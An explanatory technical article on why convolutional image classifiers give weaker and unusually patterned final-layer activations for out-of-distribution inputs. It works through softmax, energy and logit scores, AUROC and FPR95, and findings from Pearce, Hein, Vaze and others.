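# Weak and unusual activations as signs of out-of-distribution inputs in convolutional networks

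## Convolutional classifiers and out-of-distribution inputs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers build one by feeding a neural network many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it returns the right labels. A common design is the convolutional network, which runs small pattern-matching filters across the picture, layer after layer. The list of labels stays fixed after training, but people can give the classifier any picture, so a classifier for dogs, cats and trucks will eventually be given a picture of a horse.

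Researchers call the horse an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, and the task of identifying such inputs OOD detection. Many detection methods use activations, the numbers computed inside the network. An unfamiliar picture often produces weaker activations near the end of the network than a familiar one, and in combinations that are rare among training pictures.

### From pixels to a prediction

A network that classifies images as dog, cat or truck receives a photograph of a dog as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer is a small block of weights, for example 27 weights covering three by three pixels in three colours. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. For patches of equal contrast, the sum is largest when the pattern in the patch matches the pattern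 of the weights. The network repeats this at every position to produce a map of where the pattern occurs in the image.

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting values are the activations. Next, pooling shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest or the average value in each small region. Filters in later layers take the maps of earlier layers as input instead of pixels, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. The progression runs from edges to textures to something like an ear or a wheel, though few filters correspond so neatly to one kind of feature.

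At the end, many modern networks average each remaining map to a single number. These numbers form the vector of final-layer activations, **z**. In ResNet-50, a widely used fifty-layer network, **z** has 2,048 entries.

One linear layer is left. It holds a weight vector **w**ᵢ for each class i, and the class's score, its logit, is a weighted sum of the entries of **z**:

$$\ell_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{z}$$

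The formula usually also includes a constant, the bias. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, include it by appending a 1 to **z**, and they found that biases were small in the trained networks they examined. The examples below omit the bias.

Finally, the softmax turns the K logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j}}$$

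These probabilities are all positive and sum to one over the known classes. No output stands for "none of these", so the network classifies the horse as a dog, a cat or a truck. The largest of the three probabilities is always at least one third, and it equals one third only when all the logits are equal, which almost never happens.

The exponential makes matters worse, because a lead of 2 in the logits becomes a ratio of about 7.4 in the probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%. (Their digit network was fully connected, not convolutional, but the softmax is the same.)

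### The logit as length and angle

A weighted sum of this kind has a geometric form, and Pearce and colleagues build much of their analysis on it:

$$\ell_i = \|\mathbf{w}_i\| \; \|\mathbf{z}\| \; \cos\theta_i$$

Here ‖**w**ᵢ‖ is the length of the class's weight vector, ‖**z**‖ is the length of the activation vector, and θᵢ is the angle between them. Training fixes the weight vector, so a new image can change only ‖**z**‖ and cos θᵢ. The length ‖**z**‖ is the activation magnitude, which measures how strongly the final layer responds overall. The cosines depend only on the direction of **z**. This direction is the activation pattern, meaning which units are active and in what proportions.

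Suppose every weight vector has length 1, the dog photograph gives a **z** of length 5, and the cosines are 0.8 for dog, 0.4 for cat and 0.2 for truck. The logits are then 4, 2 and 1. Halving the length of **z** reduces them to 2, 1 and 0.5. Dog still wins, but by a smaller margin, so the softmax is flatter. If **z** instead keeps its length of 5 but turns until all three cosines are 0.4, every logit is 2 and no class wins. Why an unfamiliar image would shorten or turn **z** depends on what the filters learned, which is covered later.

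The logits don't fully preserve the split between the length of **z** and the cosines. A network with 2,048 activations and 1,000 classes has at least 1,048 independent directions in which **z** can move without changing any logit. Such a move can lengthen **z** and lower the cosines by amounts that cancel exactly, so the change can't be detected from the logits alone.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

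An in-distribution input comes from the same distribution as the training data, for example another dog photograph from a similar source. Every other input is out-of-distribution (OOD). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) divides OOD inputs by what has changed. In semantic shift the classes change, while in covariate shift the classes stay the same but the images look different, as when sketches replace photographs. The division isn't perfect, since new classes also change the pixels, but it helps to separate three kinds of test image that papers often group under one name.

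**Novel classes.** Some out-of-distribution inputs belong to classes that were absent from training. The cleanest tests split a single dataset by class, so that the object differs but the camera, cropping and resolution stay roughly the same. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard version, which trains on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, and tests on the other four. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) identifies 655 validation images in ImageNet-1k, the standard thousand-class photograph collection, that belong to none of the thousand classes. One of them shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but is labelled "electric ray".

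Some researchers train a classifier on one dataset and test it on an unrelated one, for example CIFAR-10 against photographs of house numbers. The objects in the test images are new, and nearly everything else about the images is too. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) criticize the popular pairing of ImageNet with the scene photographs of Places for mixing semantic and covariate shift. A detector might do well on this pairing without detecting that the object is new.

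Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, describe a related problem with detectors fitted on sample OOD images. Such a detector may learn to recognise the dataset those images came from, and testing it on new images from the same dataset won't reveal this. They recommend holding out an entire dataset for testing.

Choosing the classes carefully doesn't always remove the ambiguity either. Vaze and colleagues discuss a benchmark that trains a model on four CIFAR-10 classes, for example aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks, and tests it on classes from a related dataset, such as bees, porcupines and babies. They say it is unclear whether the model responds to the new kinds of object or to low-level differences in the images.

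**Corrupted images of known classes.** Benchmark designers disagree about whether a detector should accept a noisy or blurred image of a known class, such as a dog. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a common benchmark suite, classifies such images as in-distribution with covariate shift, and in its "full-spectrum" test a good detector accepts them. *MARVEL* (2026), which works with medical images, classifies them as OOD, with a difficulty between that of novel classes (the hardest) and unrelated datasets. Both choices can be reasonable. Yang and colleagues note that for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, one may want a model to reject anything that departs from its training images. But rejecting a blurred image then counts as a success in *MARVEL* and an error in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test.

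Papers also grade OOD images as near or far. Below, near OOD images closely resemble the known classes, and far OOD images plainly do not. Some benchmarks use the terms differently. *OpenOOD* (2022) calls a set near if it has only semantic shift and far if it adds an obvious change of domain. By that rule, pictures of clothing are near OOD for a classifier of handwritten digits, because the two datasets have a similar background style. Before comparing "near" results, it helps to check which images were used.

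### Three scores from the logits

A post-hoc detector works on a network that someone has already trained and leaves its weights alone. It computes one number per image, the score, and rejects the image if the score falls below a threshold. In the convention used here, a higher score always means more in-distribution. Three basic scores need only the logits:

$$\text{maximum softmax probability} = \max_i \, p_i$$

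$$\text{maximum logit} = \max_i \, \ell_i$$

$$\text{energy} = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j}$$

Maximum softmax probability is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, introduced the maximum logit as a detector for large sets of classes. The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. Their energy has a minus sign in front, after the convention in physics, and they flip it back before using it as a score, so the formula above is their negative energy. (They also allow for a temperature parameter, set to 1 here.)

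The dog photograph has logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. The maximum softmax probability is 54.6 / 64.7, or 0.84. The maximum logit is 4. The energy is log 64.7, or 4.17. The table repeats these calculations after four changes to the example.

| Change | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 4 | 4.17 |
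| Add 3 to every logit | 7, 5, 4 | 0.84 | 7 | 7.17 |
| Halve the length of **z** | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63 | 2 | 2.46 |
| Turn **z** until every cosine is 0.4 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.10 |
| Raise the cat logit to 4 | 4, 4, 1 | 0.49 | 4 | 4.72 |

Adding 3 to every logit raises the maximum logit and the energy by exactly 3 and leaves the softmax where it was. The reason is that adding a constant c multiplies every exponential by the same factor, eᶜ, which cancels between the top and bottom of the softmax fraction. Liu and colleagues derive an identity that amounts to the same thing:

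$$\log(\text{maximum softmax probability}) = \text{maximum logit} - \text{energy}$$

A constant shift changes both terms on the right equally, so it cancels in the difference. The paper illustrates this loss of information with two real images, one from CIFAR-10 (the training distribution) and one of a house number. Their top softmax probabilities are nearly the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, while their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. This single pair shows only that such cases exist.

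Halving the length of **z**, unlike subtracting a constant, changes all three scores. In the third row of the table, it lowers the maximum softmax probability from 0.84 to 0.63. Pearce and colleagues compare this effect to raising the temperature of the softmax, a standard way of flattening it. Wang and colleagues use a common shorthand that classes maximum logit and energy as sensitive to feature magnitude and maximum softmax probability as insensitive to it. The claim about softmax probability is too strong. Vaze and colleagues write more carefully that the softmax removes "much of" the magnitude information.

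The third and fourth rows have the same maximum logit, although the length of **z** changed in one and its direction in the other. A low maximum logit can therefore come from weak activations, an unusual pattern, or both, and we can't tell which from that value alone.

The last row shows the case that worried Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues. ImageNet has many classes that look alike, so a familiar photograph can fit two of them equally well. The softmax then splits the probability between them, and the image gets a low score, 0.49 here, only because its exact class is unclear. The maximum logit stays at 4, and the energy goes up.

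### AUROC and FPR95

To test a detector, researchers score in-distribution and OOD images and check how well the scores separate the two groups. Suppose there are 20 in-distribution images and five OOD images. Of the in-distribution images, one scores 1, one scores 3, four score 4, and the other fourteen score between 5 and 7. The OOD images score 0.5, 2, 3.5, 4.5 and 8.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random OOD image. With 20 in-distribution and 5 OOD images, there are 100 pairs. The OOD image at 0.5 scores lower than all 20 in-distribution images, the one at 2 lower than 19, the one at 3.5 lower than 18, the one at 4.5 lower than 14, and the one at 8 lower than none. So 71 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 71%. A perfect detector gets 100% and random guessing gets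 50%. A value well below 50% means that the score distinguishes the two groups but tends to rank OOD images higher, so reversing its sign turns 30% into 70%.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the in-distribution images. A lower FPR95 is better. In this example, the detector must accept 19 of the 20 in-distribution images, which puts the threshold at 3. It then also accepts three of the five OOD images, those at 3.5, 4.5 and 8, so the FPR95 is 60%.

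The same change in scores can affect the two measures quite differently. Suppose the in-distribution image at 3 had scored 1.5 instead. Only one pair changes order, so the AUROC falls from 71% to 70%. But the threshold has to drop to 1.5 to keep 19 in-distribution images, so the OOD image at 2 is also accepted and the FPR95 rises from 60% to 80%. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, whereas FPR95 depends heavily on the few in-distribution images with the lowest scores.

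## Why missing features give weak and unusual activations

Ordinary training uses only pictures of the known classes and never rewards a weak response to an unfamiliar one, such as a horse, so it isn't obvious why the response should be weak. Yet the maximum softmax probability detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC mostly between 75% and 99% in the experiments that Pearce and colleagues ran or collected from other papers, compared with 50% for chance. Methods designed to measure this kind of uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points. Pearce and colleagues' explanation for why softmax confidence works has two parts: which features of an image survive to the final layer, and how training arranges the class weight vectors.

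### The network as a filter

A filter responds most to patches that match its weights, and training determines what those weights match. The edges that early filters detect occur in nearly any photograph, but later filters become more specialised. The last layer can only compute weighted sums, so the classes must already form separate clusters when their activations reach it, and training adjusts the filters until they do. A pattern that separates dogs from trucks helps with this. The colour of the wall behind them mostly doesn't, and the network tends to lose it on the way. (Pearce and colleagues are cautious about this step, and write only that such information "is thought to be compressed out".)

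To see how this affects an image of a new class, suppose the dog, cat and truck classifier has only four final-layer activations, with one responding to a dog's muzzle, one to a cat's pointed ears, one to fur and one to wheels.

| Image | Muzzle | Pointed ears | Fur | Wheels | Length of **z** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Cat | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
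| Horse | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Horse pulling a cart | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The horse has fur and a face a little like a dog's, but none of the other features, so its **z** is short. It also points in a slightly different direction from the dog's (their cosine is 0.82). The horse with the cart has a **z** as long as any training image's, but it combines fur with wheels, which no training image does. Its **z** has a cosine of 0.48 with the dog's and the cat's, and 0.6 with the truck's. So missing features make the activations weak, and familiar features in an unfamiliar combination make the pattern unusual. Many images will show both effects to some degree.

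This argument usually holds, but a new object could match several filters strongly by chance, and nothing in the training prevents that. The argument also applies only when comparing patches of equal contrast, because doubling every pixel value in a patch doubles the weighted sum, however poor the match.

### Measurements on digits, clothing and small photographs

To illustrate this account, Pearce and colleagues trained a LeNet, a small, early convolutional network, with 64 final-layer activations. They trained it on three classes of MNIST (handwritten digits) and tested it on Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). They then trained a second network with the datasets swapped. For each network, they show six images of known classes and four OOD images, each with the length of **z**, its largest cosine with any class weight vector, and the top probability. They use the largest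 cosine to measure how familiar the activation pattern is.

| Trained on | Shown | Length of **z** | Largest cosine | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three digit classes | Six known digits | 8.1 to 10.0 | 0.64 to 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Three digit classes | Four clothing images | 1.3 to 3.9 | 0.23 to 0.58 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| Three clothing classes | Six known clothing images | 5.4 to 11.3 | 0.56 to 0.73 | 1.0 |
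| Three clothing classes | Four digits | 2.8 to 5.8 | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.60 to 1.0 |

Even for the known images, the cosine is well below 1. This is partly because ReLU outputs are never negative, while weight vectors usually contain some negative entries, so the two can't line up exactly.

Most of the OOD images are clearly lower on both measures, but two are not. One clothing image given to the digit network has a **z** of length 3.9, less than half that of any known digit shown. But its largest cosine is 0.58, not far below theirs, and the network still gives it a top probability of 0.994. One digit given to the clothing network has a length of 5.8 and a largest cosine of 0.56, both within the range of the known clothing. Its top probability is 1.0, so none of these three numbers shows that it is unfamiliar.

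For a broader test, they used ResNet-18, an eighteen-layer relative of ResNet-50 with 512 final-layer activations. They trained it on each of five datasets in turn: MNIST, Fashion MNIST, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10). Each time, they used images from the other four datasets as the OOD images. Both the length of **z** and its largest cosine tend to be lower for OOD images, with some overlap in the histograms.

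The AUROC of each quantity, used alone as a score, indicates how large the overlap is. Over the 20 pairs of datasets, it averages 86.3% for length and 89.8% for the largest cosine. Both AUROCs are above 50% in every pair, so the effect has the same direction in all of them. The largest cosine has the higher AUROC in 16 pairs. Both AUROCs are lowest when the network is trained on CIFAR-100 and the out-of-distribution inputs come from CIFAR-10, at 70.1% for length and 76.2% for the largest cosine. These two datasets are among the pairs that look most alike.

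These are mostly tests on unrelated datasets, and Pearce and colleagues warn that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of OOD data. But the drop in magnitude also appears in other networks. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found smaller activations in the later layers as they rotated the test images or added noise.

### Random images from the whole input space

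Any OOD dataset covers a tiny part of the space of possible images. If a network works as a filter, it should be most confident, among all possible inputs, about those that resemble its training data. Pearce and colleagues tested this on images small enough to sample at random. They shrank the MNIST digits to nine by nine pixels, made every pixel black or white, and trained a small convolutional network on all ten digit classes. Of the 2⁸¹ possible images (about 2.4 × 10²⁴), they drew 2²⁷ (about 134 million) uniformly at random and kept the five that the network classified most confidently in each class.

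The selected images are noisy, but the paper reports that they all contain features reminiscent of the digits. This supports the filtering account, since nobody chose the images for their resemblance to anything. The support is limited because the sample covers only about one in 18 quadrillion of the possible images, the resemblance is judged by eye, and the test measures confidence rather than the length or direction of **z**. The selected images also had top probabilities of 0.99 or more, so a detector based on the maximum softmax probability would accept them even though they are random noise.

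### Why both changes lower softmax confidence

Let i be the class with the largest logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by its exponential gives

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{\|\mathbf{z}\| \left( \|\mathbf{w}_j\| \cos\theta_j - \|\mathbf{w}_i\| \cos\theta_i \right)}}$$

Every bracket is negative, because class i has the largest logit. If ‖**z**‖ shrinks while the angles stay the same, every exponent moves towards zero, so every exponential grows towards 1 and the top probability falls towards 1/K. This holds for any arrangement of the class weights, provided the biases are negligible.

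Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T. Dividing the length of **z** by T gives the same logits, so the activation magnitude acts as an inverse temperature.

An example with three classes illustrates the effect of direction. Their weight vectors have length 1 and lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If **z** points along one of these vectors, its cosines with the three are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If **z** points midway between two of them, the cosines are 0.5, 0.5 and −1.

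| Direction of **z** | Length of **z** | Logits | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along one weight vector | 6 | 6, −3, −3 | 0.9998 |
| Along one weight vector | 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.69 |
| Midway between two | 6 | 3, 3, −6 | 0.50 |
| Midway between two | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.45 |

At length 6, turning **z** to the midpoint lowers the top probability more than shrinking it to length 1 does. Shrinking **z** after that makes little difference because the two leading classes are already tied.

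Smaller changes have much less effect. Halving the length from 6 to 3 along one weight vector lowers the top probability only to 0.978, and turning a **z** of length 6 by 30 degrees lowers it only to 0.994. Both changes together lower it to 0.926. This is about 0.074 below 1, while the shortfalls from the separate changes add up to only about 0.028. An image whose activations are both somewhat weak and somewhat unusual therefore stands out more than the sum of the two effects would suggest.

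### When a lower cosine raises confidence

Unlike a shorter **z**, a lower cosine doesn't always reduce confidence. Pearce and colleagues give a two-dimensional counterexample with weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). When **z** is (1, 0), it lies along the third weight vector and the top probability is 0.665. When **z** turns to (0.9, −0.44), its length hardly changes and its largest cosine falls from 1 to about 0.90 (the paper prints 0.8), but the top probability rises to 0.700. This happens because softmax confidence depends on the gaps between logits, and the winning logit drops by only 0.1 while the logit of the class at (0, 1) drops by 0.44.

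The largest cosine fell here without an equal rise in the others: the three cosines add up to 0 before the turn and to about −0.44 after it. Evenly spread weight vectors rule this out. Evenly spread means here that the vectors have equal length and that every pair has the same cosine, −1/(K−1), where K is the number of classes. The vectors then add up to zero, and so do their cosines with any **z**:

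$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \cos\theta_i = 0$$

If the largest cosine falls, the others must rise by the same total amount. For two classes, this means confidence falls, because the second cosine is just minus the first. Pearce and colleagues also prove that confidence falls for three classes, and they argue that it falls for large numbers of classes by treating the weight vectors as roughly perpendicular. They assume that it falls for the numbers in between.

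The three-class proof considers only two ways of turning **z**: towards another weight vector within the plane that contains all three, or out of that plane. Each turn lowers confidence, but of any two activation vectors, the one with the lower largest cosine doesn't always have lower confidence. For example, a **z** of length 6 midway between two weight vectors has a largest cosine of 0.5 and a top probability of 0.50. Another **z** of length 6, tilted out of the plane so that its cosines are 0.49, −0.245 and −0.245, has a slightly lower largest cosine but a top probability of 0.98, because its other two cosines are much lower. A network with three classes and hundreds of final-layer activations has many directions outside the plane in which **z** can tilt.

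Pearce and colleagues also offer a simplified formula for thinking about confidence, with c for the largest cosine:

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\, e^{-\|\mathbf{z}\| \left( \frac{1}{K-1} + c \right)}}$$

They interpret ‖**z**‖ as the strength of the distinguishing features and c as the familiarity of their combination. The formula assumes evenly spread weights and sets every cosine except the largest to −1/(K−1). They say they gave up some accuracy for readability, and the loss can be large. The formula summarizes well why weak activations matter, but it is unreliable for images that fall between two classes. For the **z** of length 6 midway between two weight vectors, it gives 0.995, when the true value is 0.50, because it ignores the second class, which is the whole reason for the low confidence.

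### Freezing the class weights

How confidence responds to direction therefore depends partly on how training arranges the class weights. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. To make this loss small, a network should put each class in a tight cluster, as far as possible from the others, with its weight vector pointing at the cluster. Pearce and colleagues prove that spreading the classes evenly is best under some idealised conditions, including classes of equal size and cluster centres at a fixed distance from the origin. In LeNet and ResNet-18 networks and the ImageNet classifier EfficientNet-B0, they found that the weight vectors had similar lengths and were spread fairly evenly. The weights matched the ideal arrangement less closely when there were many classes, because related classes such as dog breeds share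 features and their weight vectors point in slightly more similar directions.

To test whether the arrangement matters for detection, they fixed the class weights of a LeNet in advance and trained only the rest of the network. The known classes were three MNIST digits, and the OOD images came from Fashion MNIST. They compared the evenly spread arrangement with three uneven ones and with a network whose class weights were trained as usual. The results are averages over three runs, with the standard error reported for AUROC.

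| Class weights | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | 99.5% | 0.011 | 98.6% ± 0.4 |
| Fixed, evenly spread | 99.6% | 0.014 | 98.9% ± 0.1 |
| Fixed, "sandwich" | 99.5% | 0.360 | 71.6% ± 0.8 |
| Fixed, "stack" | 99.3% | 0.276 | 69.5% ± 1.3 |
| Fixed, "lopsided" | 99.2% | 0.079 | 73.6% ± 6.0 |

The "sandwich" is the arrangement from the counterexample above. For the "stack", the weights had to change gradually during training because the optimisation would otherwise have failed, so "fixed" is not quite accurate.

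Accuracy stays within half a point of 99.5% throughout, yet AUROC drops by 25 points or more in the uneven arrangements. This can happen because accuracy depends only on whether the correct logit is the largest, whereas detection depends on the size of the gaps between logits for images that played no part in training. A classifier's accuracy on its known classes is therefore a very poor guide to how well its confidence will detect new ones.

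The loss is also at least seven times as high in the uneven arrangements as in the network that trained as usual, which explains why ordinary training would avoid them. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the features, because the filters beneath the fixed weights had to adapt to them and may have learned different features. The experiment also used a small network and a single, easy pair of datasets, so I'm reluctant to expect a gap of the same size elsewhere.

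Evenly spread class weights don't by themselves prevent high confidence on inputs far from the training data. In a toy problem with only two input numbers, Pearce and colleagues found that the class weights were well arranged, but the network was still highly confident about such inputs. Two numbers provide hardly any features to extract, so the network has nothing to filter out.

### Scaling an image up

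Such toy problems are a common reason for distrusting softmax confidence, and a theorem supports this distrust. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network by a large enough number brings the network's confidence as close to 100% as one likes.

The proof rests on the fact that a ReLU network is linear in pieces. Its input space divides into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Now take an input **x** and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line can't leave a region and come back to it later. With finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one for good. From then on the logits are

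$$\ell_k(\alpha \mathbf{x}) = \alpha \, (\mathbf{v}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}) + a_k$$

where **v**ₖ and aₖ no longer change. The gap between the largest logit and any other grows in proportion to α, and the softmax approaches 1. If the gap to the second class grows by 0.5 for each unit of α, an α of 20 adds 10 to it, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical **v**ₖ in a region, which is a very weak condition for a trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't help, since a larger α can make up for any fixed T.

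The inverse-temperature argument also works in reverse. Scaling up the input approximately scales up **z**, and a longer **z** means higher confidence. The filtering account can't rule out this increase, because a filter's output grows with contrast even when the input matches the filter poorly.

Pearce and colleagues reply that real images can't grow without limit because pixel values have a maximum, and anyone can check whether an input exceeds it. By "far from the training data" they mean an unfamiliar kind of image within the valid range, whereas Hein and colleagues mean a large α. Pearce and colleagues also ask whether a brightened digit should count as OOD. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images because pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

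So neither the theorem nor the reply settles what happens to valid images. Hein and colleagues tested this, first by finding the smallest scaling factor α that gave 99.9% confidence on images of uniform random noise. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of these scaled images were outside the valid range. In a similar experiment, they put the scaled noise back into the valid range, and the normally trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence in 98.7% to 99.9% of cases, although the images contained no digits, animals or vehicles.

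I think this result is compatible with the random-image test, even though the most confident inputs there resembled digits. If noise is uniform between 0 and 1, scaling it by 10 pushes nine pixels in ten above the maximum, and cutting them back to 1 leaves a mostly white image with darker specks. Among 134 million random black-and-white images, almost certainly none would have nine white pixels in ten, so the random-image test had practically no chance of finding this kind of failure.

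Hein and colleagues also searched for small changes to smoothed noise images, at most 0.3 per pixel, that would raise the networks' confidence. With these changes, all four normally trained networks gave an average top probability of 1.000. AUROC fell to between 0% and 3.5%, so the networks were more confident about the altered noise than about nearly all real test images. The altered images had no visible structure resembling the training data. Pearce and colleagues reasonably exclude deliberately constructed inputs from their claims, but the result still bears on what "feature" means in the filtering account, because a filter responds to whatever matches its weights, even though a person may see nothing there.

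Networks can learn to be less confident about such images. Hein and colleagues trained a second set of networks on noise as well as the usual pictures. During training, they searched around each noise image for the variant that the network was most confident about, and penalised that confidence. The share of scaled noise images that got more than 95% confidence within the valid pixel range dropped to 0% for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but was still 50.2% for house numbers. The theorem applies to these networks too, but within the valid pixel range, high confidence on noise depends on how the network is trained.

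## How training and depth produce the difference in magnitude

The filtering account describes how a trained network responds to an unfamiliar image. A new network has random weights, so it has not learned to respond more strongly to a dog than to a horse. The difference in magnitude develops during training, so we start with how a single training step changes **z**.

### What one training step does to z

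For an image whose correct class is c, the cross-entropy loss in terms of the logits is

$$L = -\ell_c + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j}$$

The derivative of L with respect to the logit ℓⱼ is pⱼ, minus 1 if j is the correct class. Each logit is **w**ⱼ · **z**, so its gradient with respect to **z** is **w**ⱼ. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{z}} L = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \mathbf{w}_j - \mathbf{w}_c$$

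Gradient descent steps against the gradient. With a small step size η, it changes **z** by

$$\Delta \mathbf{z} = \eta \left( \mathbf{w}_c - \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \mathbf{w}_j \right)$$

So **z** moves towards the correct class's weight vector and away from the average of all the weight vectors, weighted by the current probabilities. To see whether this makes **z** longer, take the dot product with **z**. For small η,

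$$\Delta \|\mathbf{z}\|^2 \approx 2\eta \left( \ell_c - \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \ell_j \right)$$

The activation vector gets longer whenever the correct logit is above the probability-weighted average of the logits. This is true of every correctly classified image, because the correct logit is the largest and therefore above the average.

The dog photograph from earlier has logits 4, 2 and 1, with a weighted average of 3.65. The dog logit is 0.35 above this average, so the step lengthens **z**. If a cat photograph had produced the same activations, the correct logit would be 2, which is 1.65 below the average, and the step would shorten **z** more than four times as fast as it lengthens it for the dog.

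For a correctly classified image, a longer **z** always lowers the loss, so no finite length is best. But Δ**z** shrinks quickly as confidence rises. In the earlier example, with three weight vectors 120 degrees apart and **z** along the correct one, the bracket in the formula for Δ**z** has length 0.46 when **z** has length 1 and 0.0004 when **z** has length 6.

Most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In a ReLU network without biases or normalization, multiplying the weights of ten successive layers by 0.99 multiplies their output by about 0.90. Weight decay therefore keeps pulling **z** towards zero while the outward pull fades, and the length tends to settle where the two balance. (Normalization layers loosen this link, because they rescale what the filters produce.)

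### Known and novel classes during training

Vaze and colleagues tracked these lengths during training in a small network with nine convolutional layers. They trained it on six CIFAR-10 classes, kept the other four as novel classes, and plotted the average length of **z** for test images from each group. The two averages were similar at the start, but the average for the known classes grew substantially more. The class weight vectors also grew, despite weight decay.

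The derivation explains why **z** grows longer for known classes, but not why it is shorter for novel images, which contribute nothing to the loss. Vaze and colleagues suggest that the network responds to novel images as it does to hard training images, which it may misclassify. For hard images, the loss pushes down the logits of the wrong classes, and a shorter **z** is one way to do that.

One version of the network has only two final-layer activations, so its six weight vectors must share a plane. A long **z** will then usually point in a similar direction to at least one of them and produce a large logit. The standard version has 128 activations, which leaves at least 122 independent directions in which **z** could grow without changing any of the six logits. The average length for novel classes was still lower in that version, so a shortage of dimensions can't be the whole cause.

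Extending the argument from hard images to novel ones is conjecture. The first half of the argument also holds only for some hard images. A training step shortens **z** only when the correct logit is below the weighted average of the logits. If the network narrowly classifies a hard image correctly, the correct logit is the largest, so the step lengthens **z**.

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a network with weight decay in which the lengths fell overall during training, yet known and OOD images still separated clearly. An increase in the lengths for known images therefore can't explain the separation in this network.

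The objection counts against growth as the explanation, but the argument still holds in relative terms. Weight decay shortens **z** for every image, while the loss counteracts this only for training images and for others that depend on the same weights. Known images could therefore end up with a longer **z** than novel ones even if **z** shrinks for both. Whether this happens depends on how much a training step taken for one image also affects **z** for another.

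### Why unfamiliar images stay near their starting point

Training changes **z** only through the weights of the filters, whereas the derivation above treats **z** as something that training can move directly. All images pass through the same filters, so a step that lengthens **z** for a dog will also change **z** for a horse.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work out how much. Write θ for all the weights below the last layer, and **x**ₘ for the training images. Treating training as continuous, and leaving out a constant factor, their equation for the movement of any image **x** under cross-entropy becomes

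$$\frac{d\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x})}{dt} = \sum_{m} \Theta(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}_m) \left( \mathbf{w}_{c_m} - \sum_{j} p_j(\mathbf{x}_m)\, \mathbf{w}_j \right)$$

$$\Theta(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}_m) = \frac{\partial \mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x})}{\partial \theta} \, \frac{\partial \mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x}_m)}{\partial \theta}^{\top}$$

The bracket is the pull on training image m from the previous derivation. It doesn't depend on **x**, so **z** can move differently for two images only because of Θ. This matrix measures how much a weight change that moves **z** for the training image also moves it for **x**.

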